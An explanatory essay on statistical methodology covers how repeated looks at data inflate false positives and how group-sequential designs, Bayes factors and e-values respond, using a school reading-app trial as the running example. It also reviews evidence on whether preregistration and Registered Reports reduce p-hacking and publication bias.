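In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the chance that an experimenter who tests at the 5% level after every new observation will get at least one significant result when there is no effect. The table combines their figures as given by Ludbrook and in Mayo's *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019).

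| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 19.4% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 50 | 32.0% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 200 | 42.5% |
| 1,000 | 53.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

(Mayo prints 23.8% for 20 looks, which is out of line with the neighbouring figures and looks like a misprint.)

These rates are lower than for independent tests, ten of which would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time, about twice as often as ten looks. The rates differ because successive looks are not independent (*The Statistical Compass*, 2026). Let z be the estimate divided by its standard error, so that p is below 0.05 when z lies beyond ±1.96. The correlation between the z-scores after n₁ and n₂ observations is √(n₁/n₂). For the ninth and tenth of ten equally spaced looks, this is 0.95, so the tenth look rarely gives a very different result from the ninth.

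Patra and Jha simulated the school district's trial 20,000 times with an app that did nothing. The district checked the scores after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000 per group, and stopped the first time p fell below 0.05. This produced a false positive in 19.5% of simulated trials by the tenth look and in 37.6% by the hundredth. A single test at the end would have produced one in 5.1%. These rates nearly match those in the table, although the district's batches were ten times as large, because the rate depends on the number and spacing of the looks, not on sample size.

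### Why sampling until significance eventually succeeds

An experimenter with unlimited time and money is certain to reach p < 0.05 even if there is no effect. To see why, suppose that the z-score after n observations is zₙ, and the experimenter then makes the sample 100 times as large. The new z-score is

z₁₀₀ₙ = 0.1 zₙ + 0.995 w

where w is the z-score of the added observations alone. The old data now hardly matter. Whatever zₙ was, the new z-score has at least a 4.8% chance of lying beyond ±1.96. The chance of failing at k such stages in a row is therefore at most 0.952ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

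The sample sizes in this argument soon become absurdly large, and the table shows that the rate rises slowly, by about five percentage points with each doubling of the number of looks. Even so, a modest number of looks produces most of the increase that a real researcher could cause, since the first ten nearly quadruple the rate.

A somewhat stricter threshold only delays a false positive. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) examines a stopping rule for A/B tests, which are experiments that compare two versions of something, such as a web page. The user stops only if p is below 0.05 and the sample is already big enough for 80% power, according to a sample-size calculator that uses the effect observed so far. But a study has 80% power when the effect is 2.80 standard errors from zero, so the extra condition just raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to 2.80. With 10,000 observations, the false-positive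 rate was still more than twice the intended 5%.

### Planning the looks in advance

Group-sequential designs let researchers look early without raising the overall false-positive rate. They work as follows:

1. Before the trial, the researchers decide how many times they will look and when.
2. They decide how strict the early looks should be compared with the later ones.
3. They calculate thresholds that a useless treatment would pass, at any of the looks, with a total probability of 5%. The calculation allows for the correlation between looks.
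4. At each look, they stop and report an effect if p is below that look's threshold. Otherwise they continue to the next look, and report no effect if the last one fails.

Stuart Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look. With five looks, it is p < 0.016, or z beyond ±2.41. The Bonferroni correction would divide 0.05 by five to give 0.010, which is stricter than necessary because the looks share data. With ten looks, the threshold is 0.0107, a figure Klim McPherson published in 1974. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson also emphasised that the trial's protocol should state how many looks there would be and when.

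Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start very strict and become looser. At look k of five, the z-score must lie beyond

±2.04 × √(5/k)

Suppose the district plans for 400 pupils per group and looks at the results at five equally spaced points. For each look, the table gives the threshold for p and the smallest gain, in standard deviations, that would stop the trial.

| Pupils per group | Pocock: p below | Smallest gain | O'Brien–Fleming: p below | Smallest gain |
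|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.016 | 0.38 | 0.000005 | 0.72 |
| 160 | 0.016 | 0.27 | 0.0013 | 0.36 |
| 240 | 0.016 | 0.22 | 0.0084 | 0.24 |
| 320 | 0.016 | 0.19 | 0.023 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.016 | 0.17 | 0.041 | 0.14 |

Pocock's design gives a large effect a better chance of ending the trial early. But at the last look, a result of p = 0.03 does not count as significant, although it would have without the earlier looks. The O'Brien–Fleming design nearly avoids this because it uses so little of the 5% early on. With only two looks, its thresholds are about 0.005 and 0.048. Ludbrook cites a simulation study that suggests the O'Brien–Fleming design is the most powerful of the standard designs.

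Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, removes the need to fix the number of looks. Researchers choose a function that sets how much of the 5% they may have used by the time they have collected a given share of the data. The simplest function allots it in proportion to the data collected. If the district looks once, halfway through, it uses 2.5% there and needs p < 0.025 to stop. The remaining 2.5% gives a final threshold of p < 0.034, which is higher than 0.025 because some of the trials that would pass it have already stopped at the halfway look. If the district adds a look, it recalculates the remaining thresholds from the same function. The guarantee assumes that the results so far do not influence the timing of the looks, so the district loses the guarantee if it looks again next week because p is nearly low enough. Ludbrook notes that statisticians have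 severely criticised the use of alpha spending for unplanned looks.

These designs control false positives but do not make the estimates accurate. If the app's true effect is 0.2, a trial that stops at the first O'Brien–Fleming look will report a gain of at least 0.72. Patra and Jha therefore say that estimates from group-sequential trials need adjusting for bias.

Ludbrook also mentions a common argument that researchers who find p slightly above 0.05 may use their results to work out a better sample size, collect the extra data, and test again without adjustment. This is wrong if they would have stopped after a significant first test, because that gives them two chances of a false positive.

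### The stopping rule principle

A reader needs to know the plan for a trial to interpret its p-value. Many Bayesian statisticians instead accept the stopping rule principle, which says that once the data are in, the reason collection stopped makes no difference to the evidence they provide about a hypothesis. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) traces the principle to George Barnard's work in the late 1940s. Leonard Savage heard it from Barnard in 1952 and thought it scandalously wrong, but later became one of its main defenders. In 1963 Edwards, Lindman and Savage called it "entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven or disproven".

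The argument for the principle is short. For any hypothesis H,

P(data, stop at n | H) = P(data | H) × P(stop at n | data, H)

If the researcher decides when to stop by looking only at the data, the data determine whether she stops at n observations. The probability of stopping there, given the data, is then 1 under every hypothesis. It therefore cancels in the Bayes factor, which divides the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another, and the result is the same as if she had planned n observations from the start. The argument fails when the reason for stopping carries information about the hypothesis beyond what is in the data. Edwards and colleagues could think only of a joke example, in which a man tries to find out how often lions drink at a pool until the lions chase him away.

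In *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, Mayo (2014) uses two researchers to illustrate the disagreement. Both obtain the same 169 observations, with z = 1.96, but one planned a sample of 169, while the other tested after every observation and stopped when z reached 1.96. Under the stopping rule principle, both have the same evidence. A frequentist gives the planned sample a p-value of 0.05, but someone who tests a true null hypothesis after every observation has about a 41% chance of reaching 1.96 by observation 169 (interpolated from the table of repeated looks).

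Mayo argues that the second researcher has much weaker evidence against the null hypothesis, because hers was not a severe test. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach make the complaint about private intentions against stopping rules in particular. Mayo answers that a stopping rule has public consequences, since it changes how often a method leads to mistakes. A researcher can also write the rule down for others to check. The complaint has more force when nobody recorded the rule, since two readers could then disagree about the p-value of data that both can see in full.

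In 1962, Allan Birnbaum tried to show that frequentists' own principles commit them to ignoring stopping rules. If someone flips a coin to choose between a precise instrument and a crude one, most frequentists agree that the result should be judged by the instrument actually used. Birnbaum combined this with the principle that researchers may discard details of the data that carry no information about the hypothesis. He concluded that two experiments provide the same evidence whenever their likelihoods, the probabilities that the competing hypotheses give to the data, are proportional. Mayo objects that his proof treats the result as if it came from a random mixture of two experiments, while the principle behind the coin example requires considering only the experiment that was run. These requirements conflict in exactly the cases Birnbaum needs. Birnbaum later rejected the general conclusion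 because it left no way to control the probability of error.

Bayesians have reasons to care about stopping rules before an experiment, even if they ignore them afterwards. *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference* points out that both Bayesians and frequentists must consider all possible outcomes when they choose a design. Gelman (2014) adds that the stopping rule enters Bayesian analysis through model checking as well as inference.

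### Late significance and the Bayes factor

At a forum in 1959, Peter Armitage asked Savage whether a Bayesian who samples long enough could also be sure of getting a misleading result. Armitage had in mind a prior that spreads belief evenly over every possible size of effect. With this prior, the 95% probability interval is the same as an ordinary confidence interval, the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Someone who samples until this interval excludes zero is certain to succeed. The prior gives an effect of exactly zero no probability, so a defender can reply that its user never doubted there was some effect. It is therefore the wrong prior for someone who thinks the effect may be zero.

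A Bayes factor that compares exactly zero with a range of other values behaves differently. Suppose that measurements have a standard deviation of 1. The null hypothesis says that their true mean is 0, and the alternative says that the true mean comes from the standard normal distribution. For n observations with sample mean m, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, give the Bayes factor in favour of the alternative as

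exp(n²m² / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1)

If the data have just reached significance, with z exactly 1.96, the sample mean m is 1.96/√n. Then n²m² is 3.84n, and the exponent is 1.92 × n/(n + 1). As the sample grows, the exponent approaches 1.92, while the divisor √(n + 1) keeps increasing.

| n | Sample mean | Bayes factor | Probability of an effect, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.7 | 63% |
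| 100 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 6% |

All four results have p = 0.05, but the first is weak evidence for an effect and the last is fairly strong evidence against one. The last result is a mean of 0.02 from a sample of 10,000. Under the alternative hypothesis, the true mean could easily be 0.5 or −1, so a sample mean this close to zero would be a coincidence. Under the null hypothesis, the sample mean should be very near zero, and 0.02 is only slightly further away than usual. For Mayo's researcher who stopped at 169 observations, the Bayes factor is 0.52, so the data favour the null hypothesis by almost 2 to 1. A Bayesian can therefore agree that she has found no good evidence of an effect without considering why she stopped.

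Statisticians call this divergence between p-values and Bayes factors the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. The exact figures depend on the alternative hypothesis. In Patra and Jha's version, a result with p = 0.034 starts to favour the null hypothesis at 173 pupils per group if the alternative predicts effects with a spread of 1, but only at 4,283 if the spread is 0.2. Still, a barely significant result is not strong evidence under any reasonable alternative. In *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) calculate that p = 0.05 favours an effect by at most 2.5 to 1.

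### How often a true null hypothesis looks false

Savage answered Armitage with a limit on how often a likelihood ratio can mislead. Suppose a researcher fixes both hypotheses in advance. After each observation, she divides the probability of all the data so far under the alternative hypothesis by their probability under the null. If the null is true, the chance that this ratio ever reaches c is at most 1/c, however long she collects data.

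The proof considers every sequence of data that brings the ratio to c for the first time. Each of these sequences is at least c times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis, so

P(sequence | null) ≤ P(sequence | alternative) / c

An experiment can reach c for the first time through at most one of these sequences, so one can add up their probabilities. The total on the left is the chance of ever reaching c if the null hypothesis is true. The total on the right is at most 1/c, because the probabilities under the alternative cannot add up to more than 1.

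A researcher who waits for a ratio of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, whereas one who waits for p < 0.05 is certain to reject it eventually. The 5% limit also applies to the Bayes factor above, which compares a single null value with a fixed average of alternatives. For a Bayes factor of 20, z must reach about 3.3 after 100 observations and 3.9 after 10,000. This threshold rises fast enough with sample size that most random fluctuations never reach it.

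The limit doesn't hold if the researcher chooses the alternative after seeing the data. Mayo describes an example by Birnbaum in which an observation can be any whole number from 1 to 100. Under the null hypothesis, all 100 numbers are equally likely. Under each of 100 alternatives, a different number is certain to appear. Whatever number comes up, one alternative fits it 100 times better than the null hypothesis does. A researcher who picks that alternative afterwards will always find a ratio of 100 against a true null hypothesis, while one who named an alternative beforehand has only a 1% chance of this. Savage's answer is sound for hypotheses fixed in advance, but Mayo points out that Armitage had raised a different case.

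### Rouder's simulations and default priors

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians. In the simulations behind his argument, as De Heide and Grünwald describe them, Rouder generated 20,000 experiments with a true mean of zero and 20,000 whose true means were drawn from the standard normal distribution. Each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or it had 25 observations. Rouder then compared how many experiments of each type ended with given odds. If the odds were accurate, true nulls should be about 3.5 times as common as real effects among experiments that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1 for the null hypothesis. The stated odds matched the actual frequencies, just as they did with a fixed sample size.

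The simulations worked because Rouder drew the real effects from the same distribution that the Bayes factor assumed. Psychologists often use default priors, which come from software or convention and which nobody need believe. The calculated odds then match the true odds only on average over hypothetical effects drawn from the prior. If every real effect were 0.2 and a researcher had a fixed sample of 100 observations, results with z at 1.96 or −1.96 would be 3.4 times as common when there is an effect as when there is none, but the formula gives odds of 0.67. Optional stopping did not cause this error, but Rouder's simulations do not show how large such errors become when researchers also choose when to stop.

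De Heide and Grünwald classify default priors by how much trouble they cause under optional stopping. Some priors for quantities that both hypotheses share, such as an unknown standard deviation, cause none. Priors for the effect itself keep the stated odds correct only on average. Priors that depend on the study's design cause the most trouble. Hendriksen and colleagues explain that the proofs require a prior that does not change with the stopping time, and several standard default methods violate this requirement. If the prior changes each time the sample grows, the stopping rule no longer cancels out.

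Hendriksen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the claim that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping. The first is that the odds do not depend on the stopping rule, which is true as long as the prior doesn't either. The second is that the stated odds match the actual frequencies, which also requires a prior that describes the real effects. The third is that the false-positive rate stays low. This follows from the 1/c limit when the null hypothesis fully specifies the distribution of the data, but it requires special priors when the null leaves something open, such as the standard deviation.

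Mayo (2026), in *Severe Testing*, argues that even a correctly calculated Bayes factor leaves out something important, and recommends also reporting how severely the claim was tested. The disagreement is partly about what readers want to know. If they have all the data and a prior they believe, they can reasonably ask what to conclude, and the stopping rule doesn't change the answer. But readers who must rely on other people's default priors have good reason to ask how often the whole procedure would mislead them.

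### E-values and their cost

E-values keep the guarantee against false positives under optional stopping without requiring anyone to believe a prior. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, with an expected value of at most one if that hypothesis is true. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2020), in *Safe Testing*, explain it as a bet. A ticket costs one dollar and pays E dollars when the data are in. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most one dollar. The chance of a payout of 20 dollars or more is then at most 5%, because a larger chance would by itself push the average above one dollar.

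Suppose the district arranges pupils in pairs, gives the app to one pupil in each pair at random and records which of the two scores higher. If the app does nothing, the app user wins half of the time. A bettor starts with one dollar and stakes a fifth of the current total on the app user in every pair. A win multiplies the total by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so the average multiplier for a useless app is

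½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 1

After 100 pairs with 63 wins, the bettor has 1.2⁶³ × 0.8³⁷, or about 25 dollars, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The running total is a likelihood ratio comparing a 60% chance of winning with a 50% chance, so the 1/c limit applies. The district can check after every pair and stop whenever it likes, and a useless app still has at most a 5% chance of ever bringing the total to 20. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid and the running total an e-process.

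Researchers can combine e-values from successive studies by multiplying them. If a first trial ends with an e-value of 4 and the district therefore runs a second, which gives 6, the combined e-value is 24. This is equivalent to the bettor putting the winnings from the first bet into the second. The guarantee holds even though the first result prompted the second trial, which would not be true of two p-values combined in the usual way.

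An e-process has less power than an ordinary test planned for a fixed sample size. In the example with 100 pairs, the bettor needs 63 wins, but an ordinary one-sided test planned for 100 pairs needs only 59. Patra and Jha simulated trials that tracked a Bayes factor as an e-process and declared an effect when it reached 20. With a useless app and 100 looks at the data, the false-positive rate was only 2.2%, partly because the limit allows for monitoring that never ends, while monitoring here stopped at 1,000 pupils per group. When the true effect was 0.2, the e-process had detected it in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group, whereas an ordinary test planned for that sample size would have detected it in 52%. By 400 pupils per group, the figures were 48% and about 81%. By 1,000, the e-process had detected the effect in 92% of trials.

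The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a researcher who can stop early does not always need the full sample. Half of the trials that found the effect had found it by 390 pupils per group. In preliminary experiments with one common test, Grünwald and colleagues found that well-chosen e-values needed about as much data as the standard method when early stopping was taken into account. A district that can plan when to check its data would usually do better with a group-sequential design, while an e-process is more useful if the district cannot say in advance how often it will check or how long the study will last.

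### Hidden studies and analyses

These methods protect against one kind of selection, the choice of when to stop. They assume that the reader sees all the data and that the researcher chose the analysis without looking at the results. If the district runs 20 separate trials of a useless app, each with a false-positive rate of 2.2%, there is a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. If the district publishes only that trial, its e-value of 20 is correct but misleading. Publishing all 20 results would solve the problem, because the average of several e-values is also an e-value. One e-value of 20 and 19 near zero average about 1, which is no evidence that the app works. An analyst could also mislead readers within a single trial by tracking an e-process for each of several outcomes, or with several rules for excluding pupils, and reporting only the one that reached 20. Patra and Jha list analysis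 choices made after seeing the data as one of the things that invalidate an e-value.

The stopping rule principle also gives no protection against a familiar laboratory habit. A researcher tests 50 people, finds nothing, decides that they were only a pilot study, and starts again with new participants. She would have published the first sample if it had given a significant result. Suppose the chance of a significant result was 50% if the effect is real and 5% if it is not. The failure to find one then multiplies the odds of a real effect by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. Because this factor is not 1, it doesn't cancel, and readers who see only the second sample can't know that they should include it.

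## Preregistration and Registered Reports

A researcher can relabel a failed study as a pilot if nobody else knows she meant it as the real test. Preregistration makes this harder because readers can compare her article with the plan she filed before seeing the data. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) report in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* that the number of preregistrations on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public repository, grew from 38 in 2012 to 36,675 by the end of 2019.

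According to Bakker and colleagues, researchers who preregister decide on the design and analysis in advance, post the plan where others can find it, and report every analysis they planned. The last step is easy to overlook, but the school district would still mislead its readers if it planned 20 tests, ran them all as planned, and reported only the best.

When researchers follow a preregistered plan, the data can influence their choice of test only where the plan leaves that choice open. In Gelman and Loken's notation, a plan that leaves nothing open replaces T(y; φ(y)), where the choice of test φ depends on the data y, with T(y; φ), where it does not.

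### A vague plan and a binding one

Wicherts and colleagues say that an ideal plan should be specific, covering every step from the hypothesis to the report; precise, so that each step has only one interpretation; and exhaustive, so that it rules out any other steps. Suppose the district preregisters its second trial, which tests only whether the reading app improves spelling. It might file either of the following plans.

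| | Vague plan | Binding plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The app will affect spelling. | Pupils assigned to the app will spell more words correctly than the other pupils. |
| Outcome | We will use a standard spelling test. | We will give one 40-word dictation in the last week of term and count the words spelled correctly. No other outcome will count as a test of the hypothesis. |
| Sample | We will recruit at least 200 pupils per group. | We will recruit 400 pupils per group and look at the scores once, after the last dictation. |
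| Exclusions | We will remove outliers and pupils who did not take part properly. | We will keep every pupil who sits the dictation, in the group we assigned. We will not remove any scores. |
| Analysis | We will compare the groups, taking background into account. | We will run one two-sided test of the difference in average scores, at the 5% level, without adjustments. |

Under the vague plan, the district can count correct words or correct letters, choose among perhaps three rules for outliers, and adjust for last year's scores or not. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible analyses. The words "at least" also let the district repeat all 12 after each new batch of pupils. In a simulation by Simmons and colleagues, flexibility in the choice of outcome and sample size alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 14.4%.

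The binding plan also rules out alternatives. If it lacked the sentence about other outcomes, the district could add a vocabulary test and present a gain in vocabulary as its main result without strictly contradicting the plan. Bakker and colleagues give a similar example from psychology. Researchers who write only that they will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale, a standard questionnaire, can still drop some questions or combine the answers in whichever way gives the best result.

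### Registration, pre-analysis plans and Registered Reports

Preregistered studies vary in how much the researchers commit to in advance. In a bare registration, researchers announce the study and give a few details. On the registry that the American Economic Association opened in 2013, for example, they list details such as the primary outcomes and the method of randomisation. They can also attach a pre-analysis plan, in which they set out exactly which hypotheses they will test and how they will prepare and analyse the data.

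For a Registered Report, the researchers make their commitment to a journal, and the journal makes one in return. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025). It works as follows:

1. The authors submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data.
2. Reviewers judge whether the study can answer a question of sufficient interest.
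3. If it can, the editor grants in-principle acceptance, which is a promise to publish the article whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the agreed methods.
4. The authors carry out the study and add the results and discussion. They need the editor's approval for even minor changes to the plan, but they are free to add exploratory analyses.

The three kinds of commitment give different protection against each step at which researchers or journals can select results.

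| Selection step | Registration alone | Pre-analysis plan | Registered Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a failed study unpublished | Readers can find the entry | Readers can find the plan | The journal has promised to publish, though authors can withdraw |
| Changing the main outcome | Visible if the entry names one | Visible | The editor must approve |
| Choosing exclusions or models after seeing the data | Usually hidden | Visible if the plan covers them | The editor must approve |
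| Choosing a design that favours the wanted result | Usually hidden | Visible, but too late to change | Reviewers can demand a better design |
| Inventing data, or filing the plan after looking at them | No protection | No protection | Little protection |

"Visible" here means only that a reader who compares the plan with the article could notice the change. A plan may help researchers less than it helps readers. Some advocates expected it to protect researchers from hindsight bias, the feeling that one had foreseen a result all along, but Blank and colleagues (2026), quoted by Rubin, report that the first empirical test of this idea did not support it.

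### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine adopted registration first. According to Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (2026), clinical trial registries date from the 1960s, when they were meant to help doctors recruit patients. A 1997 US law created the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, and many major journals began to require registration soon after 2001.

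Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

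Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), about the same share as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the fall in positive results. Tougher comparisons don't explain it, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Journals' preference for positive results can't explain it either. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the change.

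In their list, 16 of the earlier trials but only 4 of the later ones had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or artery width, which a treatment can usually change more easily than the number of deaths. This shift does not explain the fall in the share of trials showing a benefit, because that share still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events.

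A bigger problem is that 12 of the 25 later trials began before 1997, so nobody can have entered them in ClinicalTrials.gov before they started, and all 12 found no significant effect on the primary outcome. Their researchers may have registered them before analysing the results, but Maziarz also cites evidence that the register at first required no information about the primary outcome. Registration probably contributed less to the fall than the figures of 57% and 8% suggest.

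Other evidence from medicine is mixed. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite one comparison that found no difference in results between registered and unregistered trials, and others that found larger effects in unregistered trials. They also cite evidence of outcome switching, in which researchers publish a different primary outcome from the one they registered, in about a third of registered trials.

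### Positive results in psychology and related fields

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard psychology articles and 71 Registered Reports. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

If a share t of hypotheses are true, and every study runs one planned test at the 5% level, then

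share of positive results = t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

With 80% power, a positive rate of 44% implies that t is 0.52, so about half of the hypotheses would be true. No value of t gives a positive rate of 96%, since the rate cannot exceed the power. The Registered Reports' results therefore look much more like those of honest testing.

The comparison does not show which feature of the format matters. As Patra and Jha point out, Registered Reports could have fewer positive results because journals publish more of the negative ones, because authors have less opportunity for p-hacking, or both. Authors may also use the format for different questions than they study in standard articles. All 15 articles in a 2014 special issue of *Social Psychology*, introduced in *Registered Reports*, replicated earlier work, and people often replicate a finding because they doubt it.

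Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish has a weaker record. In 2025, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues presented *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, which matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. About 68% of the results were positive in each group, though the 99% confidence interval for the difference is wide enough to include a fall from 68% to about 55%. Effect sizes did not differ significantly, but the preregistered studies had larger samples, with an average of 960 participants against 537.

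Wiseman and Watt found a much larger difference in parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. They examined a registry at the University of Edinburgh whose administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and nearly always ask for revisions. Once the administrators accept a plan, nobody can hide or change it. Of 100 hypotheses in the registered studies, 16% were supported, compared with 46.6% of 204 hypotheses in unregistered studies from the same journals. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* also offered an early form of Registered Reports from 1976 to 1992. In its registered articles, 8.4% of results were significant, compared with 28.4% in its other articles.

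Some of the gap in the newer study must come from publication bias, because the registry also posts unpublished results, while the comparison group contains only published articles. Watt also helped found the registry. Still, parapsychology is an unusual test of research methods because, if psychic abilities do not exist, a sound procedure should support about 5% of hypotheses. The registered studies came much closer to this than the others, but 16% is still about three times that rate, and chance is unlikely to explain the excess. Wiseman and Watt mention flaws in the experiments and missing results as possible reasons. Eight of the 53 registered studies had not yet returned results, and researchers had discontinued five more.

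Two other studies from 2026 found smaller differences. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science articles. It found full support for the hypothesis in 45% of the 134 preregistered studies that stated one, compared with 57% of the studies that were not preregistered. But 93 of those 134 studies had not preregistered the hypothesis given in the article, because the registration contained either no hypothesis or a different one.

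*Brain Association Studies in 2024* (2026) covers 515 studies that looked for links between the brain and psychological traits or behaviour. Only 26 of them were preregistered. At least one link was significant in 21 of those 26 (81%) and in 97% of the others.

### Results just past the threshold in economics

The share of positive results is a crude measure of p-hacking because it also depends on how many hypotheses are true. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022; published in a journal in 2024) used a more direct measure in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021.

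Without selection, z-scores of 1.97 should be about as common as z-scores of 1.95. But researchers who want p < 0.05 have a reason to favour the higher score, so a surplus of results just above 1.96 and a shortage just below it are signs of selection. Brodeur and colleagues calculated what share of results with z-scores between 1.46 and 2.46 were significant. The share was only 1.8 percentage points lower with preregistration, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

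A pre-analysis plan appeared to help. Among the preregistered trials, the share of results on the significant side of the threshold was about 10 percentage points lower when the trial had a plan, and the difference was significant in four of five versions of the analysis. Publication bias also seemed weaker. A significant result was an estimated 1.38 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one if the trial had a plan, and 2.09 times as likely if it did not.

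Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if its researchers had registered it at any time before it ended, and as having a complete plan if its researchers had attached any written document. When they required registration before the trial began, only 29 articles qualified, and the results in those articles still clustered just past the significance threshold. Some of the trials they counted as preregistered may therefore have had plans that came too late or left too much open to prevent selection.

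### Why the comparisons are not experiments

In all of these studies, researchers either chose whether to preregister or did so because a funder or journal required it. Those who choose to preregister may be more careful in other ways and would have p-hacked less anyway, which would make preregistration look more effective than it is. It could also look less effective than it is, since researchers may preregister when they expect sceptical readers or are already confident of the result.

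Matching studies by topic or adjusting for the authors' institutions removes only measured differences. Settling the question would require an experiment that randomly assigns researchers to preregister or not, then follows their studies to the end, whether or not they are published. Such experiments are rare. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (2025), a review covering preregistration and other measures such as reporting guidelines and data sharing, lists 105 studies, of which only 5 were randomised.

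Outside medicine, the largest differences come from Registered Reports and the Edinburgh registry, where someone other than the researchers examines the plan. Differences are smaller or absent where researchers can file whatever they like. One would expect this pattern if the content of a plan matters more than the preregistration label, and studies of the plans themselves support that explanation.

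### Vague plans and undisclosed changes

Bakker and colleagues scored 105 OSF preregistrations on how well they restricted 29 researcher degrees of freedom. Each of these choices scored 0 if the plan left it completely open, 2 if the plan settled it, and 3 if the plan also ruled out alternatives. About half of the plans used a form with 26 detailed questions, and the rest used a form with almost no guidance. The median score was 0.81 with the detailed form and 0.57 with the other, and the best plan scored 1.47.

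The scoring was strict. For instance, no plan included a promise that the article would contain no other primary outcomes, but the researchers may have thought this was obvious. Strict scoring does not explain all of the problems, though. Outliers were not mentioned in 58% of the plans on the detailed form and 85% of those on the other form. Two coders reading the same plan agreed on the number of hypotheses only 14% of the time, and readers need to know that number to check whether the article reports them all.

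Researchers also depart from the plans they file. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 300 psychology preregistrations with the published articles and found inconsistencies, often undisclosed, in the measures, data collection, statistical model and criteria for drawing conclusions. Maziarz cites other research by van den Akker's group, in which about half of preregistered psychology studies left out at least one planned hypothesis. Brodeur and colleagues describe a similar check by Franco and colleagues, who compared articles from a US programme of survey experiments with the original questionnaires. About 40% of the studies did not report all the experimental conditions, and about 70% did not report all the outcomes.

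Some gaps in preregistered plans are unintentional. Maziarz describes a study in which van Drimmelen and colleagues watched medical researchers carry out a registered trial in the Netherlands. The researchers made some decisions without noticing that there were alternatives, so they could not have put those decisions in a plan.

### The retraction of a paper on rigorous research

In November 2023, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues reported in *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, that new findings replicated at a high rate. They argued that this justified confidence in practices such as preregistration. The 17 authors included Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*.

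The journal retracted the article in September 2024, after a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer and an investigation of more than seven months. One of the reviewers in the investigation quotes the retraction notice in a blog post, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024). According to the notice, the authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although they wrote in the article that they had. They had also chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data, misstated the hypotheses that the project was designed to test, and reported the data incompletely.

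Jessica also found that "original discoveries" sometimes meant effects from pilot studies and sometimes effects from the later confirmatory studies. The claim of high replicability depended on which set the authors meant. She looked for preregistrations of the pilots, which the article said existed, and found only a handful.

Critics could establish all this because the project's files were public. Openness therefore helped correct the record, but only after publication and only because a few people spent months reading the files. Before publication, two peer reviewers had complained about the lack of detail on the pilots. In a comment on Jessica's post, Andrew Gelman adds that many published articles have similar faults and are never retracted. The case removes one piece of evidence for preregistration, but it is not evidence that preregistration fails when researchers actually do it.

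### Objections and replies

Preregistration does not improve a weak theory. Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in Maziarz's summary, argue that the credibility of results depends on how well theories explain the phenomena, not on the correct use of statistical tests. The district could file a perfect plan without any idea of why an app should improve spelling. If the trial failed, it could blame the dictation, the age of the pupils or the 15 minutes a day, and would learn very little.

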